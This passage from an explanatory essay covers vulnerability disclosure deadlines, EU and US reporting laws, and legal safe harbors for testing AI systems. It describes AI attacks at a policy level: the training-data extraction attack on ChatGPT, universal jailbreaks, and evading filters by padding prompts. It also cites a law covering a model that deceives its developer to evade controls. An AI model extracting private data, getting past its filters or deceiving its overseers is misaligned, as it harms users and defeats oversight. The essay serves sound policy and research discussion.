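All of these rules are voluntary and cover disclosure to the public. Laws such as the EU Cyber Resilience Act set separate deadlines for companies to notify authorities.

### Does the threat of publication speed up patches?

The best-known evidence dates from 2010. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. Some of the vulnerabilities had become public before the vendor had a patch, while others were still private. The paper estimated the chance that a vendor would patch a still-unpatched vulnerability at any given moment, and how that chance changed when the vulnerability became public.

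A vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. A vendor with a 1% daily chance would take 69 days to reach a 50% chance of having released the patch. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27 days. Vendors responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source projects responded faster than companies with closed code.

This is decent evidence that publicity makes vendors hurry, but it doesn't show that 30 days works better than 90. The researchers could not choose at random which vulnerabilities became public, so the public ones may have differed in ways that also affected how fast they were fixed. They also measured what happened after publication, while a deadline is supposed to work beforehand, because the vendor wants to have a patch ready in time. A credible threat of publication probably has some of the same effect, but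 we can't tell from the study how much, or how much faster a vendor can work when it is already trying.

Project Zero's own record is more relevant. The team said in 2020 that vendors had fixed 97.7% of its reports within the 90-day deadline, according to Security Magazine. But that figure has no comparison group, and vendors would probably want to fix the serious, well-documented bugs the team reports even without a deadline. Vendors may also have fixed some of these bugs faster by delaying work on other reports. When Silvanovich consulted vendors about the new policy, they warned her that a very tight deadline would lead them to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones. They also feared that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying, which is one reason she is phasing it in.

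### The chance that someone else finds the bug

Anthropic bases the cut mainly on rediscovery, which occurs when someone else independently finds a bug still under embargo. If that person is an attacker, the embargo hides the bug only from the people at risk. Anthropic argues that AI has undermined two assumptions behind the old deadlines, that rediscovery was rare and that fixes were written at human speed.

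If r is the chance that others find a particular bug in any given month, the chance that nobody finds it for T months is (1 − r)^T, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − r)^T.

| Length of embargo | r = 2% a month | r = 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 20% |
| 1.5 months | 3% | 28% |
| 3 months | 6% | 49% |
| 12 months | 22% | 93% |

If a vulnerability has a 2% chance of being rediscovered each month, shortening the embargo from three months to one lowers the chance of rediscovery during the embargo by only 4 percentage points, which hardly justifies the shorter deadline. If the monthly chance is 20%, the reduction is 29 percentage points.

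The lower rate is close to an estimate from before the current AI tools. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were discovered at least twice within a year, or 1.3% to 1.8% a month. The 20% column is just an illustration. Anthropic reports "a higher rate" of rediscovery but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell which column is closer to the actual rate.

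The available evidence suggests that the chance of a bug being found twice has risen, but not by how much. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but some of that increase would occur if more people were sending reports, even if the chance for each bug stayed the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* counts 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, more than a fifth, though some may be bugs that Anthropic's own models found twice.

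The clearest case involves PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw and a related one. Both firms were on the defenders' side, but the formula doesn't distinguish such firms from criminals. It also treats all bugs alike, although several people may find an obvious bug within days if any good model can detect it, while a subtle one may stay hidden for years. A better policy might set deadlines by how easy a bug is to find, but the finder can only guess at that.

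A bigger problem with using rediscovery to justify a shorter deadline is that publication tells every attacker about the bug at once. If a vendor needs 60 days to produce a patch no matter what the finder does, and r is 20%, there is a 36% chance that someone else finds the bug in that time. But if the finder publishes on day 30, attackers will almost certainly know about it for the whole second month. The shorter deadline then makes users less safe, unless they can protect themselves without a patch, such as by turning off the affected feature.

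If the shorter deadline leads a vendor to patch in 30 days instead of 90, the chance that someone else finds the bug before it is patched falls from 49% to 20%, and the vendor's users are better off. A high rediscovery rate is therefore a strong reason to want faster fixes, but a shorter deadline is a good way to get them only if vendors are able to patch faster.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

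By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the low share doesn't by itself show that a 30-day deadline is too short. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to its ledger since his previous count in September. He also found that only 15 findings had been marked as fixed over the same period, which is harder to explain by the timing of the reports.

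False reports also burden maintainers, who have to investigate each one before rejecting it. Anthropic passes some findings to outside security firms, which confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed. But only 1,862 of the reports that maintainers received had gone through those firms. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, the curl maintainer, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he had analyzed 34 by early November and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities.

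Those reports came through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that uses its most capable models to find bugs in important software. The program produces far more findings than Anthropic's dashboard shows. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 between April and July. Other researchers have similar tools. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quoted Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, on the "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who search code with language models.

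The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects shorter deadlines to make this worse. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, he warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied to such fears that every bug Project Zero had reported to a volunteer project in 2026 had been fixed in under 30 days, except one that took 31.

Silvanovich's figures are encouraging, but they describe Project Zero's reporting, which differs from Anthropic's. Project Zero holds itself to high standards for reproducing and explaining each bug, and she accepts that vendors may treat poorer reports differently. Volunteers can evidently fix one well-reported bug in 30 days, but they may not be able to fix a dozen in that time if they must first sort them from a dozen false reports. Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a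 manageable pace before it sends a project many findings. For a small project, those promises probably matter more than whether the deadline is 30 or 45 days.

A patch also has to reach users. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that organizations that install patches monthly are now slower than disclosure. For example, a project under Project Zero's future rule might release a patch on day 29, the day after a hospital installed its monthly updates. The details would become public on day 30, and the hospital would be exposed for almost four weeks unless it installed the patch early. Anthropic's wait after the patch would protect this hospital, at least from attackers who can't work out the bug themselves.

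OpenAI made a similar forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. It therefore left its timelines open-ended, and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed number of days. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without consent if attackers are using the bug, if the vendor doesn't respond or isn't working diligently, or if it considers publication essential to safety or the public interest.

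This is easier on overworked maintainers, but it brings back the problem of open-ended delay that deadlines were meant to solve. Vendors cannot tell from the policy how long they may delay, and OpenAI alone decides what counts as diligent. A year-long embargo is almost sure to fail if the rediscovery rate is 20% a month, but it will probably hold if the rate is 2%.

The PHP case gives some support to both companies' positions. Two firms found the same bugs, as Anthropic would predict. But OpenAI, the PHP maintainers and their partners worked on the response for about two months, twice as long as Anthropic would normally allow for a critical bug. They used part of that time to prepare protections at companies such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, before the flaws became public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI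 drew from the experience, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Anthropic's exceptions for complex repairs would probably have covered PHP, but if cases like this become common, those exceptions will matter more than the 30-day deadline.

### A 90-day embargo on a flaw in ChatGPT

These companies wrote their outbound policies for software bugs. In 2023, researchers applied the same kind of deadline to a language model.

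On July 11, 2023, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues discovered that they could get ChatGPT to emit passages from its training data word for word. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28, exactly 90 days later, following the custom in software security. They reported that about $200 worth of queries had produced more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, some containing personal contact details.

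An embargo made sense because anyone who knew about the attack could have repeated it, and the people whose details the model had memorized could do nothing to protect themselves. In this respect, the flaw was like the leaked address in the retailer's chatbot.

It is much harder to say what would have counted as fixing the flaw. The easiest repair for OpenAI was to block the particular request the researchers used. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun responding to such requests with a warning that they might violate its terms. Blocking the request leaves the memorized text in the model. The researchers thought the vulnerability was that the model had memorized so much, and that their prompt was only one way to exploit it.

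A more ambitious repair would be to train the model to withhold memorized text however someone asks for it. It is difficult to verify that this has worked, because a tester can try a thousand prompts without learning much about how the model will respond to the next one. The most thorough repair is to remove the data and train a new model. That would be slow and expensive, and the new model might still memorize something else.

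So on November 28 there were at least three possible answers to whether the vendor had fixed the flaw. A 90+30 rule would have required a single answer, because the extra 30 days depended on whether there was a patch. Silvanovich describes a mild version of this problem in ordinary software, especially in code that runs on a company's own servers, where outsiders can't inspect it. Under her solution, Project Zero will still check whether bugs are fixed and report what it finds, but the result no longer changes the publication date. That seems a better model for AI flaws than either 90+30 or Anthropic's rule, which still counts one of its deadlines from when "a patch is available". The researchers could publish on a fixed date and explain that OpenAI had blocked their method but that the model still contained the data.

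Anthropic's new deadlines would have allowed publication on September 29, or on October 14 if the flaw had counted as less than high severity. That is probably enough time to add a filter but not nearly enough to train a new model. But some of the usual reasons for a long embargo don't apply, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. Nobody has to install an update, and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. A short deadline for the filter therefore looks reasonable. If retraining takes a year, a long embargo would mostly delay the news that the model had memorized personal data.

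Several things have changed since the researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI has released several newer generations of models, and the researchers' results don't show how much the current ones would reveal. Project Zero and Anthropic are moving away from the 90-day custom the researchers followed. AI companies have also set up programs for reports about model behavior, and a researcher who submits a jailbreak through one of them may have to accept confidentiality terms with no publication date.

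## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and reporting required by law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. It sets legal deadlines for manufacturers to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, whereas Anthropic and Google can change their own disclosure deadlines at will.

Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027, but Article 14, on reporting, began to apply on September 11, 2026, as scheduled. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting website the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). On November 16, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper described the reporting duties as in force, with their original deadlines, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

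Later EU legislation does not seem to have changed the reporting requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records a new provision on the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, applicable from August 2, 2026, but it concerns the AI Act's security requirements. A separate measure, still a proposal when the law firm blog Alston Privacy covered it in March 2026, would let companies file incident reports under several EU laws through a single entry point.

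### Who must report, and what

The duty to report falls on the manufacturer. The Act's text on EUR-Lex defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they sell there. The duty also covers products already on the market and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products the manufacturer no longer supports.

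Free software that nobody sells is mostly outside the Act. The volunteers who maintain curl probably have nothing to report under Article 14, but a company that sells a router containing curl must report if attackers exploit a curl bug in the router. Organizations that provide sustained support for open-source projects have a limited reporting duty from December 2027.

A vulnerability, under the Act, is a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as actively exploited once there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates a bug on her own router has not exploited it in this sense. The Act's introduction adds that good-faith discoveries should not be subject to mandatory notification. Even a very dangerous bug that no vendor knew about does not trigger the duty without evidence of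 an attack, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out. (Mondaq republishes articles by law firms.)

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into its updates.

The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Under the European Commission's guidance, that is when it is reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment. It then owes three reports:

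- An early warning within 24 hours, naming the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, describing the product, the general nature of the exploit and what users can do.
- A final report within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, covering the severity, the impact, the remedy and anything known about the attacker.

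For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

All of these reports go through one website to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That team forwards them to its counterparts wherever the product is available. It can delay forwarding in exceptional circumstances, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. A separate legal act, linked from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, specifies the conditions for delay.

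Reporting a vulnerability under these rules does not make it public. Article 14 separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and the national team may inform them if the manufacturer is too slow. The EU adds a vulnerability to its public database only after a fix or workaround exists and the manufacturer agrees.

Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* warns of fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On a literal reading, manufacturers already have to report, but the Act's fines for failing to do so begin only in December 2027, because the Act brought forward Article 14, which sets the reporting duty, but not the article on fines. Even then, small companies will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

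### One exploited bug on the clock

Suppose a company in Utrecht sells a baby monitor with a phone app. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a researcher named Emil tells the company that anyone who knows a monitor's serial number can watch its video. The company doesn't have to report the bug to the authorities, because it has no sign that anyone has misused it.

On Thursday, a customer complains that a stranger's voice came out of the monitor. The company checks its logs, and by 10 a.m. on Friday, March 5, it is reasonably certain that an intruder used Emil's bug. It must send the early warning by 10 a.m. on Saturday and the fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Monday, March 8. It must also warn the affected parents, who can then unplug their monitors.

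On March 9, the company tells customers how to switch off remote viewing, and on March 18 it releases an update. If the deadline is counted from the update, the final report is due on April 1. But switching off remote viewing is arguably a mitigating measure, so a careful company would report by March 23. If the company never offered a remedy, no final report would be due, although the Dutch team could ask for an interim one.

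Emil has no duties under Article 14. If he gave the company 30 days, he can publish on March 31 whether or not it has filed its reports. He could also report the bug to the Dutch team, but under Article 15 this is voluntary and creates no new obligations for him. Help Net Security notes that the website does not yet take voluntary reports.

### The disclosure policy required from December 2027

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have duties that help Emil's first message reach the right person, which Article 14 does not do. They must "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure", provide a contact address for reports, and tell users where to find the policy. Users must be able to reach the manufacturer by some means other than an automated tool. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the vulnerability it fixed, but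 may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

This makes a VDP compulsory for a large share of the software sold in the EU, much as CISA's directive did for US agencies. But the Act specifies far less about what the policy must contain. It sets no deadline for replying to a report and no limit on the length of an embargo, and it does not require manufacturers to promise not to sue researchers. Its introduction encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting them. A manufacturer could probably satisfy the Act with a policy that CISA would reject. Products already on the market by that date are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

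### China's rules bind the finder too

China's regulations on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on September 1, 2021. They require manufacturers to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

The rules also bar researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the vendor has a remedy, unless they have assessed the need with the vendor and informed the authorities. Researchers may not release tools for exploiting it or give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. If Emil worked in Shanghai, he couldn't publish a bug just because his 30-day deadline had passed, and he couldn't take an unpublished bug to CERT/CC if the vendor ignored him.

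In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud employee reported Log4Shell, a critical bug in widely used logging software, to the American foundation that maintains the software. Chinese media reported the next month that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the bug.

Early reports can help a government warn potential victims, but they also give it a supply of unpatched vulnerabilities. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that China's system passes reports to bodies connected with the country's intelligence services. The same year, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter warning that the draft Cyber Resilience Act could tempt European governments to do something similar.

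The final Act is much narrower than the Chinese rules, since it covers only vulnerabilities that attackers already use and leaves researchers free to publish. But its articles on reporting do not ban using the reports for espionage. By contrast, CISA's directive excludes reports submitted by the public from the US government's process for deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret.

### Whether a flaw in a chatbot would trigger the Act

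The Act does not cover many chatbots. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes the Commission's guidance of July 27, under which software that runs remotely is generally not a covered product. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* applies this to software that people use only through a browser. However, an installed app is a product, and so is the remote processing it depends on if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. The same model could therefore be covered when a customer uses it through the developer's phone app but not through the developer's website.

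The guidance is not binding, and Orrick thinks the Commission may later explain how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. Until then, a retailer that puts a rented model into its app can't be sure whether the model counts as part of its product.

Suppose that it does, and take the four findings about the retailer's chatbot from the beginning. If an intruder gets the chatbot to reveal customers' addresses, the retailer almost certainly has to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. EU data protection law may require another report of the same event.

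It is doubtful whether the retailer would have to report a jailbreak that produces a poison recipe. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people outside the system, so a lawyer could argue that the prompt exploits a weakness. But the Act's requirements for products are mostly about protecting data, functions and networks, and the recipe affects none of these. The retailer would also need reliable evidence that the user was malicious, not just curious. It is unclear whether someone who has an account but breaks its terms is acting without the owner's permission. The answer would be much clearer for a jailbreak that made an AI agent run malicious code on a customer's computer.

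Article 14 would not require reports of the smaller refunds for customers with foreign-sounding names or the invented returns policy, because nobody attacked anything. For the same reason, it would not cover a chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to a patient who asked an honest question.

### What AI laws require instead

Laws written for AI cover some of these harms. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

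- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The item on fundamental rights matters here, because it can cover discrimination.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An ordinary shopping chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main high-risk rules, so this duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

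Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance, sets deadlines in days. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work).

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, defined by the amount of computation used in training, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE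 Act, which was amended to be closer to SB 53, creates a similar duty with a shorter deadline.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours | Applies since September 11, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 |
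| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Applies since August 2, 2025; the Code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
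| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### The report that comes before the harm

Suppose a researcher tells an AI developer about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, including requests for poison recipes. Nobody has misused it yet. None of the duties in the table requires the developer to report the jailbreak, fix it or answer the researcher.

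Two months later, a murderer uses the jailbreak to poison one person. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved. California's law probably wouldn't apply, because one death is far below its threshold for a catastrophe. Neither the Code nor California's law would have required the developer to read the researcher's email.

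SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law excludes behavior that appears in a test designed to bring it out, and an outside researcher would most likely find the behavior through such a test. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak that has harmed nobody generally doesn't qualify.

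The Code of Practice comes closest to a disclosure policy for AI safety. Its signatories agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. Evaluators have to follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. That is a firmer limit than the Cyber Resilience Act sets for ordinary software. However, the Code protects only evaluators who meet certain conditions, not every customer who finds a jailbreak.

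### Arguments for and against a duty to accept reports

Governments could close this gap by requiring AI developers to receive and answer outsiders' reports of flaws. This requirement would help because deadlines under the reporting laws generally start when a company learns of a problem, so a company that ignores outsiders' reports may face a later deadline than one that reads them. A dated acknowledgement would also make it harder for a developer to claim after an accident that nobody had warned it. CISA's directive shows that a government can impose such a requirement without setting a deadline for every repair.

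The most obvious objection is that developers would receive too many reports. curl's maintainers have struggled with false reports even though finding a bug in curl takes some skill, or a tool that can substitute for it. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something wrong and take a screenshot. If the law required a reasoned answer to every report, triage staff would have less time for those describing dangerous flaws. Developers could require a minimum of evidence, but a developer that wanted fewer reports could require too much.

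The law would also have to define which reports developers must accept. Using "vulnerability" in the security sense would exclude the biased refunds, while using "flaw" in its broad sense might include every falsehood a model produces. Companies may also worry that a record of known, unrepaired flaws will help anyone who sues them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, merely notifying the authorities does not increase a company's liability, but a court could still ask what the company knew and why it did nothing.

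Requiring developers to pass every report on to a government would be riskier, because a leak of the collected jailbreaks would give criminals prompts they could use the same day.

These objections are strong against automatic forwarding and fixed repair deadlines, but weaker against a modest duty for the largest developers to publish a contact address, acknowledge serious reports and record what they did about them. This duty would cost these companies little compared with what they already spend on testing. No law has tried it for AI flaws outside security, so its effect on model safety is unknown. It also would not settle whether the researcher had been allowed to run the test, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may never send the report.

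## HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research and its legal limits

A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects research done in good faith and within the rules. Since 2022, HackerOne has offered its customers standard wording for security research, called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a second text that covers tests of AI systems. A company that adopts it makes a legal promise to outsiders who test its AI, including those who look for problems other than security bugs.

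### What an adopter promises

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which is less than a page long, defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test for, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. Bad faith may include withholding a finding until the company pays, stealing sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competitor.

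The older Gold Standard covers only "a security flaw or vulnerability". The AI safe harbor's phrase "unintended outcome" also covers the retailer's smaller refunds for customers with foreign-sounding names and its invented returns policy, since the retailer presumably intended neither. But the definition mentions only people who use the system. If an employer's screening program rejects a job applicant, the user is the employer, so a study on behalf of rejected applicants is covered only if fairness counts as part of the system's safety. A company friendly to the research would read the definition that way, but others might not.

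If the research meets the definition, the adopter promises the researcher three things:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technical protections.
- If somebody else takes legal action, it will make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and it has the information.

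The last promise gives the researcher a helpful witness but doesn't pay for a lawyer. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, offers security researchers more protection in its own safe harbor. Before it passes details of a report to another affected company, it gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher.

HackerOne's text covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. Whether the retailer "controls" the rented model inside its chatbot is debatable.

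The research must also be "reported to us while this program is active". Taken literally, this condition gives no protection to a researcher who compares a thousand refund offers and finds no bias, because there is nothing to report. HackerOne almost certainly did not intend this, but a cautious researcher would report the negative result too.

HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, adds two principles that are missing from the statement. An adopter should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection afterwards. If the adopter and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. HackerOne names no arbitrator, so a serious dispute could still end up in court. According to the guide, adopting the safe harbor does not change a program's scope, so a company could display the badge without listing its chatbot among the systems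 open to testing.

### Who has adopted it

HackerOne's announcement does not name any adopters of its AI safe harbor. It mentions Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs only as HackerOne customers. A customer adopts the safe harbor by changing a setting, which adds a badge to its program page. To turn the setting off later, the customer has to ask HackerOne. Researchers can check a program's page for the badge, but HackerOne's announcement and guide do not give the total number of adopters.

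pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an unofficial analysis of unpublished data, found the older Gold Standard in 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29%. The AI version is probably rarer, because customers have to opt in to it, while HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programs. In the same audit, 135 programs had paused submissions. HackerOne does not explain in its statement whether a paused program is still "active".

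Companies have a self-interested reason to adopt the safe harbor text. Some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, and HackerOne suggests that clear authorization may help show that a researcher's access to customer data was not a reportable breach.

### When a prompt might be a computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it, but they usually must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. American courts disagreed for years about whether people exceed their authorized access when they use a computer for a forbidden purpose.

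The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. His department let him use the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his reason. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are closed to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract can close a database or only a technical barrier can.

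A public chatbot's text box is open to every customer, so under *Van Buren*, a researcher who types a jailbreak into it probably doesn't commit a crime just by breaking a rule about what to type. If the prompt makes the chatbot fetch another customer's address, the case against her is much stronger, because the address came from records that were closed to her. A prompt that produces a poison recipe is harder to classify. A prosecutor could call the model's refusal a barrier, but the model composes the recipe on request rather than retrieving it from a private file.

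*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the law on such attacks is complicated, but treats the risk as real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

In 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and a later administration can change it. The department defined the protected research as a search for security flaws. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, thinks the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

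This gap may matter less than it seems for tests of bias. The department also told prosecutors not to bring cases that rest only on a breach of a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial judge concluded that researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the CFAA by creating fake accounts in violation of the sites' terms. But higher courts don't have to follow a trial judge, and neither the policy nor the ruling stops a company from suing for breach of contract.

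Longpre and colleagues describe a company's safe harbor as protection against civil liability, not criminal liability. They are right insofar as a company cannot control prosecutors, but a company that authorizes the research in advance removes much of a prosecutor's case under the CFAA.

Permission works similarly in the UK, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and, as enacted, contains no defense for public-interest research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities under certain safeguards. If the defense covered only vulnerabilities, someone testing an AI system for bias would still depend on the company's permission.

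Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

US copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is copyrighted, so researchers who break a digital lock to study a program may violate this section even if they never distribute a copy. A willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be a crime, which might worry researchers who seek bounties.

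Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a type of work over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). An exemption for good-faith security research already existed when a petitioner, Weiss, asked for a new one for research on bias in generative AI.

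The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records the argument that followed. HackerOne, several academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted the exemption to also cover other harmful output. They argued that AI companies restrict access with account requirements, limits on the number of prompts, and filters. A researcher might get past a filter by adding text to a prompt it would otherwise block.

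Groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the exemption could cover any disc player with AI in it. They and a coalition of copyright owners also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office cannot suspend. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research.

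The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe anyone's copyright. But the evidence concerned AI that companies run as an online service, and she concluded that researchers lose access to it because the company controls the service and can close their accounts, not because of Section 1201. An exemption would not reopen those accounts. She also thought Section 1201 was unlikely to cover the researchers' methods.

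According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had made a different recommendation.

So the researchers lost partly because they probably hadn't needed an exemption in the first place. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the explanation that common research techniques do not violate Section 1201. (The Center hosts the Hacking Policy Council, so it had an interest in finding some good news.)

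But a judge in a private lawsuit could disagree with Perlmutter. Her reasoning also covers only online services. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a car to study an AI model inside it is circumventing a lock in the ordinary sense, and the exemption for security research may not cover her if she is looking for bias. If the carmaker owned the software and had adopted HackerOne's text, its promise not to sue over bypassed protections would help her.

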